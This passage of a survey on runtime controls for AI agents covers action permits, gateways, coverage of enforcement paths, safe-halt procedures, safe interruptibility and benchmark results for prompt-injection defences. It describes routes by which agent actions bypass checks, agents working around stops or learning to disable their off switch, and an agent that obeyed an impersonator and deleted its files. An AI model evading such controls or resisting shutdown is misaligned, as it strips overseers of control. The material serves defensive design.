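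For the invoice payment, t is the payment tool, op is "pay", and p contains the invoice number, amount and account. The identity, id, covers the employee the agent works for, the service account, the agent's session and their permissions. The context, ctx, contains the user's original request and what the agent has done and read since, and ts is the time. Context can change the verdict. For example, an email to a partner company looks less routine if the agent has just queried customer data.

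AARM also requires a check to defer an action if a rule refers to missing context or if two rules of equal priority conflict. If nobody resolves the deferral in time, the action is denied by default.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, works out the conversion in more detail:

1. Faramesh extracts the parts of the request that affect execution and discards the model's explanation for it.
2. It puts the fields in a fixed order, fills in defaults and replaces synonyms with a standard vocabulary. The result records the actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact and context.
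3. It computes a hash of this form, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes.
4. A policy function takes the action, the policy and the current state, and returns permit, defer or deny. If the function fails, the result is a denial.
5. If the result is permit, Faramesh issues a signed permit tied to the hash. The tool refuses to act without a matching one.

A permit to pay 3,200 euros to one account therefore can't be used to pay 3,300 euros or to pay a different account. Each permit also works only once unless the policy allows repeats. When 64 parallel processes submitted the same request a million times in total, Faramesh never executed it twice. This could prevent the duplicate payment after an abrupt stop described earlier, but that depends on what goes into the hash. The retry would count as a new payment if the hash included a timestamp, and two genuine invoices for the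 same amount would count as one if it left out the invoice number.

On a single workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61. Fatmi calls the boundary non-bypassable, but he lists its correct placement on every execution path as an assumption. His own figures fit the claim poorly. He reports that in normal operation 99.93% of attempts did not execute without a valid permit, which implies about seven unauthorised executions per 10,000 attempts. He attributes these to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test.

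AARM's latency figures are estimates, while Fatmi's were measured on a prototype. Neither work tests its standard form on a broad range of real tasks. Converting actions to a standard form suits payments, which have a few well-defined fields. A shell script has no comparable form, so Tether runs commands before judging them.

### Separating the agent from the component that writes

In the designs so far, the agent asks for an action and something decides whether to let it through. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) goes further and gives the agent no ability to write in the first place. GitHub hosts software projects, and the specification covers agents that help to run them, for instance by filing bug reports. The process has three stages:

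1. The agent runs behind a firewall with a read-only credential. To file a bug report, it calls a tool as usual.
2. A gateway checks the format of the request and adds it to a file. It has no access to GitHub's programming interface, so nothing changes on the site yet.
3. A separate job collects the file through GitHub's own storage. This job has permission to write. It validates each request, removes dangerous content, enforces limits on the number of operations and then makes the changes.

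The write credentials must never enter the agent's environment, prompts or logs. An attacker who takes over the agent completely through an injected instruction gains read access and the ability to submit requests, but invalid requests fail. The agent can't choose which bug report or discussion to change unless the workflow's author allows it.

Applied to invoices, this design would have the agent write a list of proposed payments, which a separate program holding the bank key would check and carry out. The agent never learns the outcome while it is working, which is fine for a batch of invoices but awkward when each step depends on the result of the last. The specification has to include placeholder numbers, for example, so that an agent can refer to a bug report that doesn't exist yet. It also describes a remaining risk that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within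 its limits, so the payment program would still pay a fraudster whose account is on file.

The specification is a working draft, and it sets out what an implementation must do, without measuring how well any implementation resists attack.

### Counting the routes that reach a check

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to find out how many of an agent's actions each arrangement of controls covers. They listed 15 paths from an agent to an effect, including calls to remote and local tool servers, file operations by the harness itself, newly started programs, direct network connections, work delegated to other agents and jobs left with a scheduler. They compiled the list in discussion with two AI models, starting from real harnesses, and it may be incomplete.

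They then considered eight arrangements of controls. A path counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, and as prevented if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network filter. It counts as bypassed if neither is true. For some paths the answer depends on how a company sets up its system. Counting the outcomes they derived for each arrangement gives this:

| Arrangement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed |
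|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission rules | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission rules and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
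| Check in the operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gateway alone checks one of the 15 paths here. Errico rates a gateway's resistance to bypass as high, but his rating assumes that the network sends all tool traffic through the gateway. Five of the paths escape every arrangement except the kernel check, which has the least informative data, mainly file paths and network addresses mixed with activity from unrelated programs.

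Adding a gateway to the permission rules doesn't raise the count, so Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel adds information but not coverage. That conclusion seems slightly too harsh, because two paths that a gateway alone may check, depending on setup, appear as bypassed when the same gateway is combined with permission rules.

The table also gives every path equal weight, whether an agent uses it constantly or never. If the invoice agent's payment tool is on a remote server, the payment takes the only path checked by all seven arrangements that include a control. If the agent also has no shell, browser or local tools, it might have few other paths, and a gateway could be enough. A coding agent that can run any command has most of the 15 paths.

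Toyoda and colleagues also tested each arrangement by replaying 15 fixed actions without a model and comparing each control's log with readings from a separate sensor in the kernel. Every run began with an action that the policy had to deny, because a control that has started may not be working yet. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis alone.

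With permission rules and a gateway, all seven tool calls reached a check, while the other eight actions (file writes, process launches, network connections and access to credentials) took effect without one. ActPlane, the kernel check, checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls, because its installed hooks didn't cover them. Together the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody ran them together. Toyoda and colleagues regard the derived results as confirmed, but for the kernel the figure of 13 is better read as a ceiling. ActPlane also failed to load on two other kernel versions they tried.

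They classified the products largely from documentation, and the largest group was gateways, which cover the fewest paths on their own. ActPlane was the only kernel-level control they found to test.

### What inspection can establish

Anyone with access to a system's code and configuration can determine whether an action passes through a check. GitHub's specification automates part of this inspection with a script that reads the workflow files and reports any agent job with write permission. The results are strong evidence because they show what the agent is able to do, rather than how it behaved in a sample of tests, but they go out of date whenever someone adds a tool.

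Inspecting the path an action takes does not show whether the rule applied to it is a good one. If someone types the invoice agent's limit as 50,000 euros instead of 5,000, every payment still counts as checked. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes two separate measures. One is the share of seven points in an agent's operation at which a control can intervene. The other is the share of attacks in a test collection that the control stops, which can be low even when it covers all seven points.

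Approvals have the same limitation. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions with a formally verified core, ensures that a required approval exists and that the agent can use it only once. It assumes that the reviewer judged correctly.

Inspection also can't show how often a gap matters. Khan found the approval-pause flaw in all five frameworks that offer such a pause, and when he connected live models to unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during the pause. But those tasks gave the models opportunities to request several actions at once. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the flaw had no effect, although an injected instruction could reliably trigger it.

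## What a safe halt has to do

Some harmful actions will satisfy every rule, however many routes a company checks, and then somebody has to stop the agent. By that time the agent has usually done part of its task, and the person stopping it may not know which part. Engineers of machines, chemical plants and railways have dealt with similar problems for more than a century, and database designers since at least the 1980s. Most of what a safe halt for software needs can be taken from their solutions.

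### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to rest under control but keeps the power on. Escalators, too, can stop gently or abruptly. Perez describes a "glide stop" for ordinary use, which slows the steps to a standstill within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency button stops them at once, and pressing it needlessly can injure riders.

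For an agent, the nearest thing to power is a running process with valid credentials. Applied to the invoice agent, the categories look like this:

| Stop | What happens to the invoice agent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Its process ends and the bank revokes its key, both at once | A payment may be under way with nothing in the ledger |
| Category 1 | It can make no new tool calls; a separate program collects the bank's last answers and completes the ledger, and then the process ends and the bank revokes the key | The stop takes longer, and harm may continue meanwhile |
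| Category 2 | It waits between two tool calls, with its process and key intact | Anyone who has stolen the key can still use it |

The right category depends on why the agent is stopping. A category 2 stop is enough while the ledger is down for maintenance. If someone is emptying the account, a category 0 stop is better, even if the finance office then needs a day to sort out the ledger. In most other cases category 1 seems a sensible default, provided it has a time limit. If the bank hasn't answered within, say, thirty seconds, the stop becomes category 0 and the payment goes on a list of unknown outcomes.

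### From escalators to agents

Perez sorts stops into four paradigms, represented by the escalator, the process plant, the railway and agentic AI. For each, he asks what kind of stop is possible, who may order it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts.

The escalator is the simplest case, because anyone nearby can see the danger and press the stop button, but people still fail to do it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The operator then ran a campaign about the buttons. When another rider was caught in the same escalator in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

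Stopping a process plant can be dangerous, so trained operators follow a written sequence. As a backup, an automatic system of sensors and valves takes the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Both depend on signals being received and interpreted correctly. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. The automatic system can also be attacked, because it runs on software. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers. An agent's stop program needs similar protection from outside attackers and from the agent itself.

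On a railway, stopping one train can endanger others, because the next train may run into it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform before stopping so that people can get off safely.

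Agentic AI combines these difficulties. The developer, the company using the agent and the cloud provider can each stop only part of the system. Halting one part may leave the activity running in another, and it does not undo effects already produced elsewhere. Unlike a train, an agent may also work around the stop.

The opposite failure also occurs. Perez reports that a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. An agent's stop button therefore can't be open to everyone the way an escalator's is. California's rules for oil refineries suggest a compromise. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A company could similarly let anyone in the finance office pause the invoice agent, but let only a few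 people, after proving their identity, revoke its keys or cancel its jobs.

How hard an agent is to stop depends more on what it is connected to than on whether it is an AI. The invoice agent uses one bank and one ledger and has no sub-agents, so stopping it is much more like stopping the process plant than stopping the worst version of the fourth paradigm. A company can keep it that way by not giving it tools it doesn't need.

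### Long tasks as sagas

An ordinary database transaction takes effect completely or not at all. To achieve this, the database typically locks the data involved until the transaction ends. That works for a transfer lasting milliseconds, but a job that runs for hours would hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, T1 to Tn, each paired with a compensating transaction. The database then guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions amend the partial result. If the job fails after step j, the full sequence is:

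T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The compensations run in reverse order, so each one starts from roughly the state its own step left. But they can't undo everything, because other users can see the result of each step as soon as it finishes and may already have acted on it. For example, a supplier who received a payment by mistake may have shipped goods before the payment is reversed.

An agent's task has a similar structure, since nobody can lock the bank's records while the agent works. To pay one invoice, the agent reserves the amount against the daily cap, pays the supplier and writes the ledger entry. The corresponding compensations are to release the reservation, request a refund and add a reversing entry.

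Where one saga ends and the next begins determines which completed steps a halt has to undo. If the company treats a batch of ten invoices as a single saga, stopping after the fourth would mean asking four suppliers to return money they were owed. If each invoice is its own saga, the four completed payments stand.

The guarantee also assumes that the compensations succeed. A database can keep retrying its own operations, but a supplier can refuse a refund, and nobody can unsend an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* therefore classifies actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last group. The envelope then does part of the halt's job before the agent acts. If an action cannot be reversed, that is a good reason to send it to a person first.

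### The halt, step by step

Putting these ideas together gives a procedure with eight steps:

1. Refuse new actions. The enforcement point denies every further tool call, and the harness releases nothing more from its queue. This comes first because the agent could otherwise keep acting during all the other steps.
2. Revoke credentials. This covers actions that would bypass the enforcement point. As Perez notes, the program around the model is conventional software, so revoking its credentials works whatever the model writes.
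3. Reach sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The halt cancels work that the agent has passed to other agents or left with a scheduler, and it withdraws their credentials as well.
4. Settle in-flight actions. For every request without an answer, a recovery program finds out whether the action took effect.
5. Compensate where possible. This applies to effects that are harmful or half-finished, and correct payments stay as they are.
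6. Preserve the record. The log, the model's inputs, the version of the envelope and running totals such as the day's spending go to storage that the agent can't alter.
7. Hand over to a person. Someone with the authority to act receives a list of what the agent did, what it left undone and what is still unknown, with any deadlines.
8. Set conditions for restart. The agent stays stopped until someone shows that they hold.

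Some of these steps conflict. If the recovery program uses the agent's bank key, revoking that key in step 2 stops the program from checking payments in step 4. The program needs a separate key, ideally one that can look up payments and request refunds but can't send money. A category 0 stop also leaves no time to write a record, so the harness has to log each action before sending it and again when the response arrives. Step 6 then only has to secure the existing log.

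Reaching every sub-agent may be the hardest step. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes an agent that prepares a financial report by having one agent search for news and filings, another extract figures from the filings and a third run code to analyse trends. Stopping only the coordinating agent would leave the other three running and using their own tools. If one of them belongs to another company, the stop order may not reach it.

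Expiring permissions limit the damage in that case. Under the Five-Plane architecture, every permission has an expiry time, and a delegated permission can't outlast the one it came from. During long tasks, a controller renews permissions at intervals. If the renewals stop, the sub-agent loses its authority when its current permission expires, even if no stop order reaches it. If permissions last ten minutes, an unreachable sub-agent can keep acting for at most ten minutes after its last renewal. However, the architecture checks a delegation only against what the parent agent held when it delegated, so if the parent later loses a permission, agents further down the chain don't automatically lose it too. The halt has to withdraw the permission from them as well or wait for it to expire.

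A stopped system also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. After a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez uses the accident to show that rules about stopping must also cover the condition in which a system is left. A software halt can fail in a similar way. Many servers automatically restart a program that has crashed, so an agent may be running again a few seconds after someone kills its process, and it will continue its work if its key is still valid.

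A safe halt should also show the person who ordered it that it has begun and which steps are finished. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed. But they saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Someone who presses a stop button for an agent and sees nothing happen may start pulling cables or deleting files, and destroy the record.

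Aviation offers a good model for restarts. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Similarly, instead of resuming on a timer after an hour, the invoice agent could stay halted until the finance office has settled every unknown payment, someone has found and fixed the cause of the stop, and a named manager has approved the restart.

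### Ten payments, one of them unknown

Suppose the invoice agent has ten invoices of 1,900 euros each to pay, for a total of 19,000 euros, just under its daily cap. A stop order arrives when the bank has settled four payments. The agent has sent a fifth, but the bank hasn't confirmed it, and the agent hasn't started the other five.

| Payments | Condition at the stop | What the halt does | What the person receives |
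|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Settled and in the ledger | Leaves them alone | 7,600 euros paid |
| 5 | Sent, no answer | Asks the bank what happened, then completes the ledger | 1,900 euros paid, unpaid or still unknown |
| 6 to 10 | Not begun | Removes them from the queue | 9,500 euros unpaid, with due dates |

Only the fifth payment is difficult. The agent sent the request and got no answer. If the bank paid and its confirmation got lost, sending the request again would pay the supplier twice. If the request never reached the bank, not sending it again would leave the supplier unpaid. The agent can't tell which happened from the information it has, and neither could a more capable model.

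An idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request harmless, solves this problem. The harness derives a key, for instance from the invoice number, and attaches it to the payment request. The bank stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the first result and moves no money. The harness can then resend the request, and the bank will pay exactly once whether or not the first attempt arrived.

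Every attempt has to use the same key, so the key can't depend on the time of sending or on a random number drawn anew for each attempt. It is safer for the harness to create the key than for the model to do so, because the model may write the request differently after a restart. The harness also has to save the key before it sends the request, because a stop between sending and saving would lose the key. The Five-Plane architecture lists an "idempotency token" among the things to save at the moment an action goes out. The bank has to support such keys and keep them for as long as the company might retry.

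During a halt, looking the payment up by its key is usually better than repeating it, because the company may no longer want to pay. If the bank finds no such payment, the request may still be on its way, so the recovery program has to wait until the request has expired or ask the bank to block the key, which stops a late request from taking effect. If the bank offers none of these options, the payment stays on the list as unknown, and someone has to check the account statement.

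Without a key, a hasty restart can do damage in two ways. When the stop arrives, the check has allowed five payments, so the running total S is 9,500 euros. If the agent restarts that afternoon, it finds no ledger entry for the fifth invoice and pays it again, which raises S to 11,400. Four more payments bring S to 19,000, and the check refuses the last one because it would exceed the day's cap of 20,000. One supplier has been paid twice and another hasn't been paid. If the restart also resets S to zero, every payment goes through and the company pays out 20,900 euros that day, which is 900 over the cap. The preserved record should therefore include the running total.

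### Six ways to interrupt an agent

The Five-Plane architecture replaces the usual choice between allowing and denying with six interruption primitives, the basic operations from which a policy can build its response. Most of them have a place in the halt:

| Primitive | Effect | Use in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition holds or an optional time limit runs out | Refusing new actions |
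| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or another authority and waits for the answer | Handing over |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Revoking credentials |
| Modify | Rewrites the proposed action before it takes effect | Little, since new actions are no longer wanted |
| Defer | Lets an action go ahead only once a condition holds, with a deadline | Conditions for restart |
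| Rollback | Returns the agent to a checkpoint and compensates for what it did since | Compensating |

A halt thus combines several primitives, and a company has to combine them carefully. A pause with a time limit lets the agent resume when the time is up, even if nobody has fixed anything, so a halt needs a pause with no time limit. Rollback restores the agent's earlier permissions along with its earlier state. If the halt narrows the permissions and then rolls back to a checkpoint from before the narrowing, the agent could regain the access it had just lost. Revoking the key at the bank avoids this, because nothing in the harness can reverse it.

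The paper argues that its six primitives cover every decision a governance system needs, though it concedes that it offers no formal proof. The fifth payment gives a reason to doubt the claim, because rollback works from a list of actions that have taken effect, and nobody yet knows whether this payment did. If the harness assumes it did, it may request a refund from a supplier that was never paid. Finding out whether an action took effect looks like a separate operation that has to come before any rollback. Cancelling jobs that the agent left with an outside scheduler also doesn't obviously fit any of the primitives, since they all act at points in the agent's own loop.

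According to the paper, rollback also has the largest gap between the specification and current production software. The paper reports measurements only for the core of the policy engine, which made decisions in a few microseconds, and leaves testing the whole system with a live agent to later work. The six primitives are therefore best read as a list of what a harness should support.

### When stopping does the harm

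Refusing new actions can be dangerous in some tasks, although it was the safe first step in the cases discussed so far. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), Pandya, Bland and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car approaching an obstacle at high speed. They argue that safety depends on the whole sequence of decisions, so judging each action separately and blocking the bad ones isn't enough.

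Their definition comes from control theory. Let ℓ(s) be the distance between the state of the world s and failure, with negative values once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent, ℓ could be the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of the agent's current situation z is:

V(z) = max over courses of action of [ min over future times t of ℓ(s_t) ]

V measures how far from failure the agent can stay if it acts only to avoid failure from now on. The agent has at least one safe course of action left if V is zero or more, and can't avoid failure if V is negative. Refusing everything from now on is only one possible course, and it may end in failure when others wouldn't. A guardrail built on this idea allows the agent's action if a safe course would remain afterwards, and otherwise substitutes an action from a fallback policy.

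Pandya and colleagues trained such a guardrail, called ReGuard, from a small language model and tested it in simulations. In one, they had three language models each steer a car past obstacles using written descriptions of the scene. They compared ReGuard with a monitor that intervenes by stopping when it predicts that the next action will cause a failure. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The car reached its goal no more often with this monitor than with no guardrail, while ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three models.

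Adding a fallback policy to the monitor didn't help much, because the monitor detected danger only when the next action would cause a crash, and by then recovery was often impossible. So a halt also has to begin earlier, while V is still at least zero.

In another simulation, an agent had a few steps to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout. One cart started at $469.89, and the agent could remove at most five items. Refusing to act would have been a failure in this case, because the agent would have overspent by more than $400. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Three smaller models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems.

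ReGuard has weaknesses that would matter in a real halt. In the driving tests, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. It also missed many of the actions it could not recover from, flagging only 56% of those after which its fallback policy failed to save the car. Training it requires a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are unsafe, and most office work has no such simulator.

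A simpler precaution is probably more realistic for most agents. Designers can mark in advance the intervals when stopping would do harm, and specify what a halt does during them. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointment system to a new server, and has switched off the old server but not yet switched on the new one. Stopping then would leave the clinic without a working appointment system, so the halt should either switch the old server back on or finish the move and then stop. The harness should choose between these within a fixed time, so that the agent can't postpone its own stop by claiming to be busy. The problem also occurs outside simulations, where driverless cars have already done harm through the way they stopped.

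### What an agent can learn from interruptions

Even a well-designed halt can teach a learning agent to avoid the work that gets interrupted. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the robot's owner shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The owner still wanted it to fetch boxes and shut it down only to keep it dry.

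The same effect can teach an agent to disable its off switch or to seek its own shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, considers a shutdown after which the agent's total reward is zero. An agent that expects more than zero from continuing does better by preventing the shutdown, and one that expects less than zero does better by causing it.

Orseau and Armstrong asked whether an agent can learn as if no interruption would ever happen again. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour with another policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them.

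A small example shows how an agent can fall short of this. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. The agent can earn 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it, for a total value of 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8. Or it can go to a place where people may interrupt it and earn 1 at every step, for a total value of 2 if nobody does. If people succeed in interrupting it at least half the time, the value of going there falls to 1.75 or less. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will then stay permanently where nobody interrupts it.

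Whether an agent learns from being interrupted depends on its learning rule. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action from the best action available afterwards, even if the agent didn't take it. A forced action therefore doesn't distort the estimate, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, including a forced one, so it learns from the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this.

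The proof requires the agent to keep exploring every situation, which it can't do if people always interrupt it in some of them. Some presses of the button must therefore have no effect, which few operators would accept in an emergency stop. The probability that a press works must rise towards 1, and one schedule that satisfies the proof sets it at 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer, but the agent then learns more slowly about the situations where people interrupt it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also notes that the method works only if this probability changes slowly enough.

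When several agents are learning, interruptions can also change the joint behaviour they learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this case.

For today's agents, the result matters mainly in training. The model inside the invoice agent usually doesn't change during a run, so it doesn't learn from a halt. But a developer who later trains the model on records of such runs could bring the bias back. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving out the interrupted runs would probably introduce a bias of its own. Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. The proof also covers only interruptions after which the agent continues, not a shutdown that ends the task.

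Even a perfectly obedient agent would need the rest of the procedure. Perez discusses a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues to rank the stop command above every other objective, so that no reward for finishing a task could outweigh it. They say it works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". For example, an invoice agent that stops immediately when asked still leaves the fifth payment unconfirmed.

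## Controlled experiments on envelopes

Every halt leaves work for someone to sort out, and blocking a harmful action before it takes effect usually leaves less. To measure how often an envelope blocks such actions, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. They then compare how many harmful or forbidden actions took effect and how many tasks the agent completed, since either number is of little use alone. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) instead compared its tightly constrained web agent with another company's product, so the constraints may not explain the difference in results.

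### Three systems from 2025

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, limits an agent to the tool calls its task needs. Its rules name the permitted tools and restrict their arguments. When the rules change, a solver (a program for logical problems) checks whether they permit more or less than before. In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, developers write rules with a trigger, such as an attempt to delete a file, and conditions to check before the action goes ahead. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, then restricts where data from each source may go.

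Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, tested Progent and CaMeL again alongside their own system, ActGov. They used AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which combines 60 user tasks with 28 attacks. AgentDyn is harder for an envelope because the agent often has to find out from an email or a web page whom to contact or what to change, while ignoring malicious instructions in the same material. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model, with tasks counted in runs without an attack:

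| Envelope | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 87.8% | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ActGov | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.7% | 60.0% |

CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models tested. It fixes its plan in advance, which works poorly when the agent learns only halfway through which account or person the task concerns. But Zhang and colleagues had to adapt CaMeL to their own test pipeline, and a system seldom performs as well as it can when a rival adapts it, so CaMeL can probably complete some tasks of this kind.

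With this model, Progent completed more AgentDojo tasks than ActGov. With GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, it completed only 38.8% of the tasks, compared with 65.3% with no envelope. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Progent's performance depends on how well the underlying model assigns permissions. They did not test AgentSpec.

### ActGov: a model extracts facts and fixed rules decide

ActGov uses a language model too, but gives it a narrower job. It works as follows:

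1. Before deployment, a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, records of harmless runs and attacks that got through. A solver searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would allow something that a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the rules need another revision. An administrator reviews the final set, which then stays fixed.
2. When a user sets a task, ActGov derives from the request the minimum set of tools and resources.
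3. For each tool call the agent proposes, ActGov fills in a form of facts. Ordinary code supplies some of them, such as whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. A model supplies others by choosing from a fixed list of answers, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source.
4. The rules take the completed form and allow or deny the call.

The invoice agent's model might classify a bank account as coming from the company's records or from an email, and a rule would deny any payment to an account taken from an email. The model can't authorise the payment itself, but if it misclassifies the account, the rules may authorise the payment on false information. The solver's guarantee doesn't cover that error. The experiments used the injected instructions that come with the two benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about attacks aimed at the classification step.

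Across both benchmarks and all four models, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with ActGov, compared with 3.1% to 11.1% without it. In runs without an attack, ActGov lowered the task completion rate by between zero and about 17 percentage points.

In AgentDyn's 280 attacked runs with DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov reduced the number of successful attacks from about 24 to 2, but the number of runs in which the agent finished the user's task also fell, from about 204 to 143. ActGov therefore prevented about 22 attacks and lost about 61 tasks. That trade-off is worthwhile if an attack would empty a bank account, but not if it would add a false entry to a calendar. Attacks are also far rarer in most offices than in this test, so ActGov would lose many more tasks there for each attack it prevented.

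### When blocking an action raises task success

An envelope can also help an agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied the simulated airline in τ²-Bench, where the tools carry out almost any well-formed request. For example, the cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. The agent gets no error message and may report success, but the database is now wrong. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

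Reddy and colleagues used small programs, which they call gates, to check the agent's calls to tools that change data before the calls run. A gate can read the airline's database but can't change it, and uses no language model. If it rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The four gates in the main experiment block cancellations that the policy forbids, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read. If a gate crashes, the call goes through.

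The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. Its success rate rose from 29.6% without gates to 42.0% with them. In a repeat with 15 new attempts per task, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent with gates. Its estimated chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. Success on these rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. It rose by 5.0 points on the other 24, which could be chance. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks recovers the total:

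(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 12.4 points

A refusal can help the agent pass a task because the benchmark checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, and one forbidden cancellation is enough to fail. In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The agent passed this task in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate checks the reservation itself, so the user's false information doesn't affect the result of the check.

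The gates were not equally good. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution, including those of a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that they left out of the main experiment:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 |
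| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Removing the passenger gate raised the success rate slightly, although that gate had made no mistakes. The increase may be noise, but an agent may also fail to find another way to finish after a correct refusal. In one task the agent kept running into rejections and failed all five attempts.

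Reddy and colleagues also tested gates in settings where they should make no difference. The tools in the benchmark's simulated shop already refuse forbidden requests, so a gate there only repeats their checks. With gates, success on eight shop tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, though a bug in the gates had blocked some corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. On BFCL, another test of tool use, the gate rejected nothing in 200 tasks.

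With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates. The model still attempted forbidden changes, which the gates rejected in 43 of 250 runs. But nobody repeated this part of the experiment, the confidence interval for the gain almost reaches zero, and results were worse with the gates on three tasks in which they fired.

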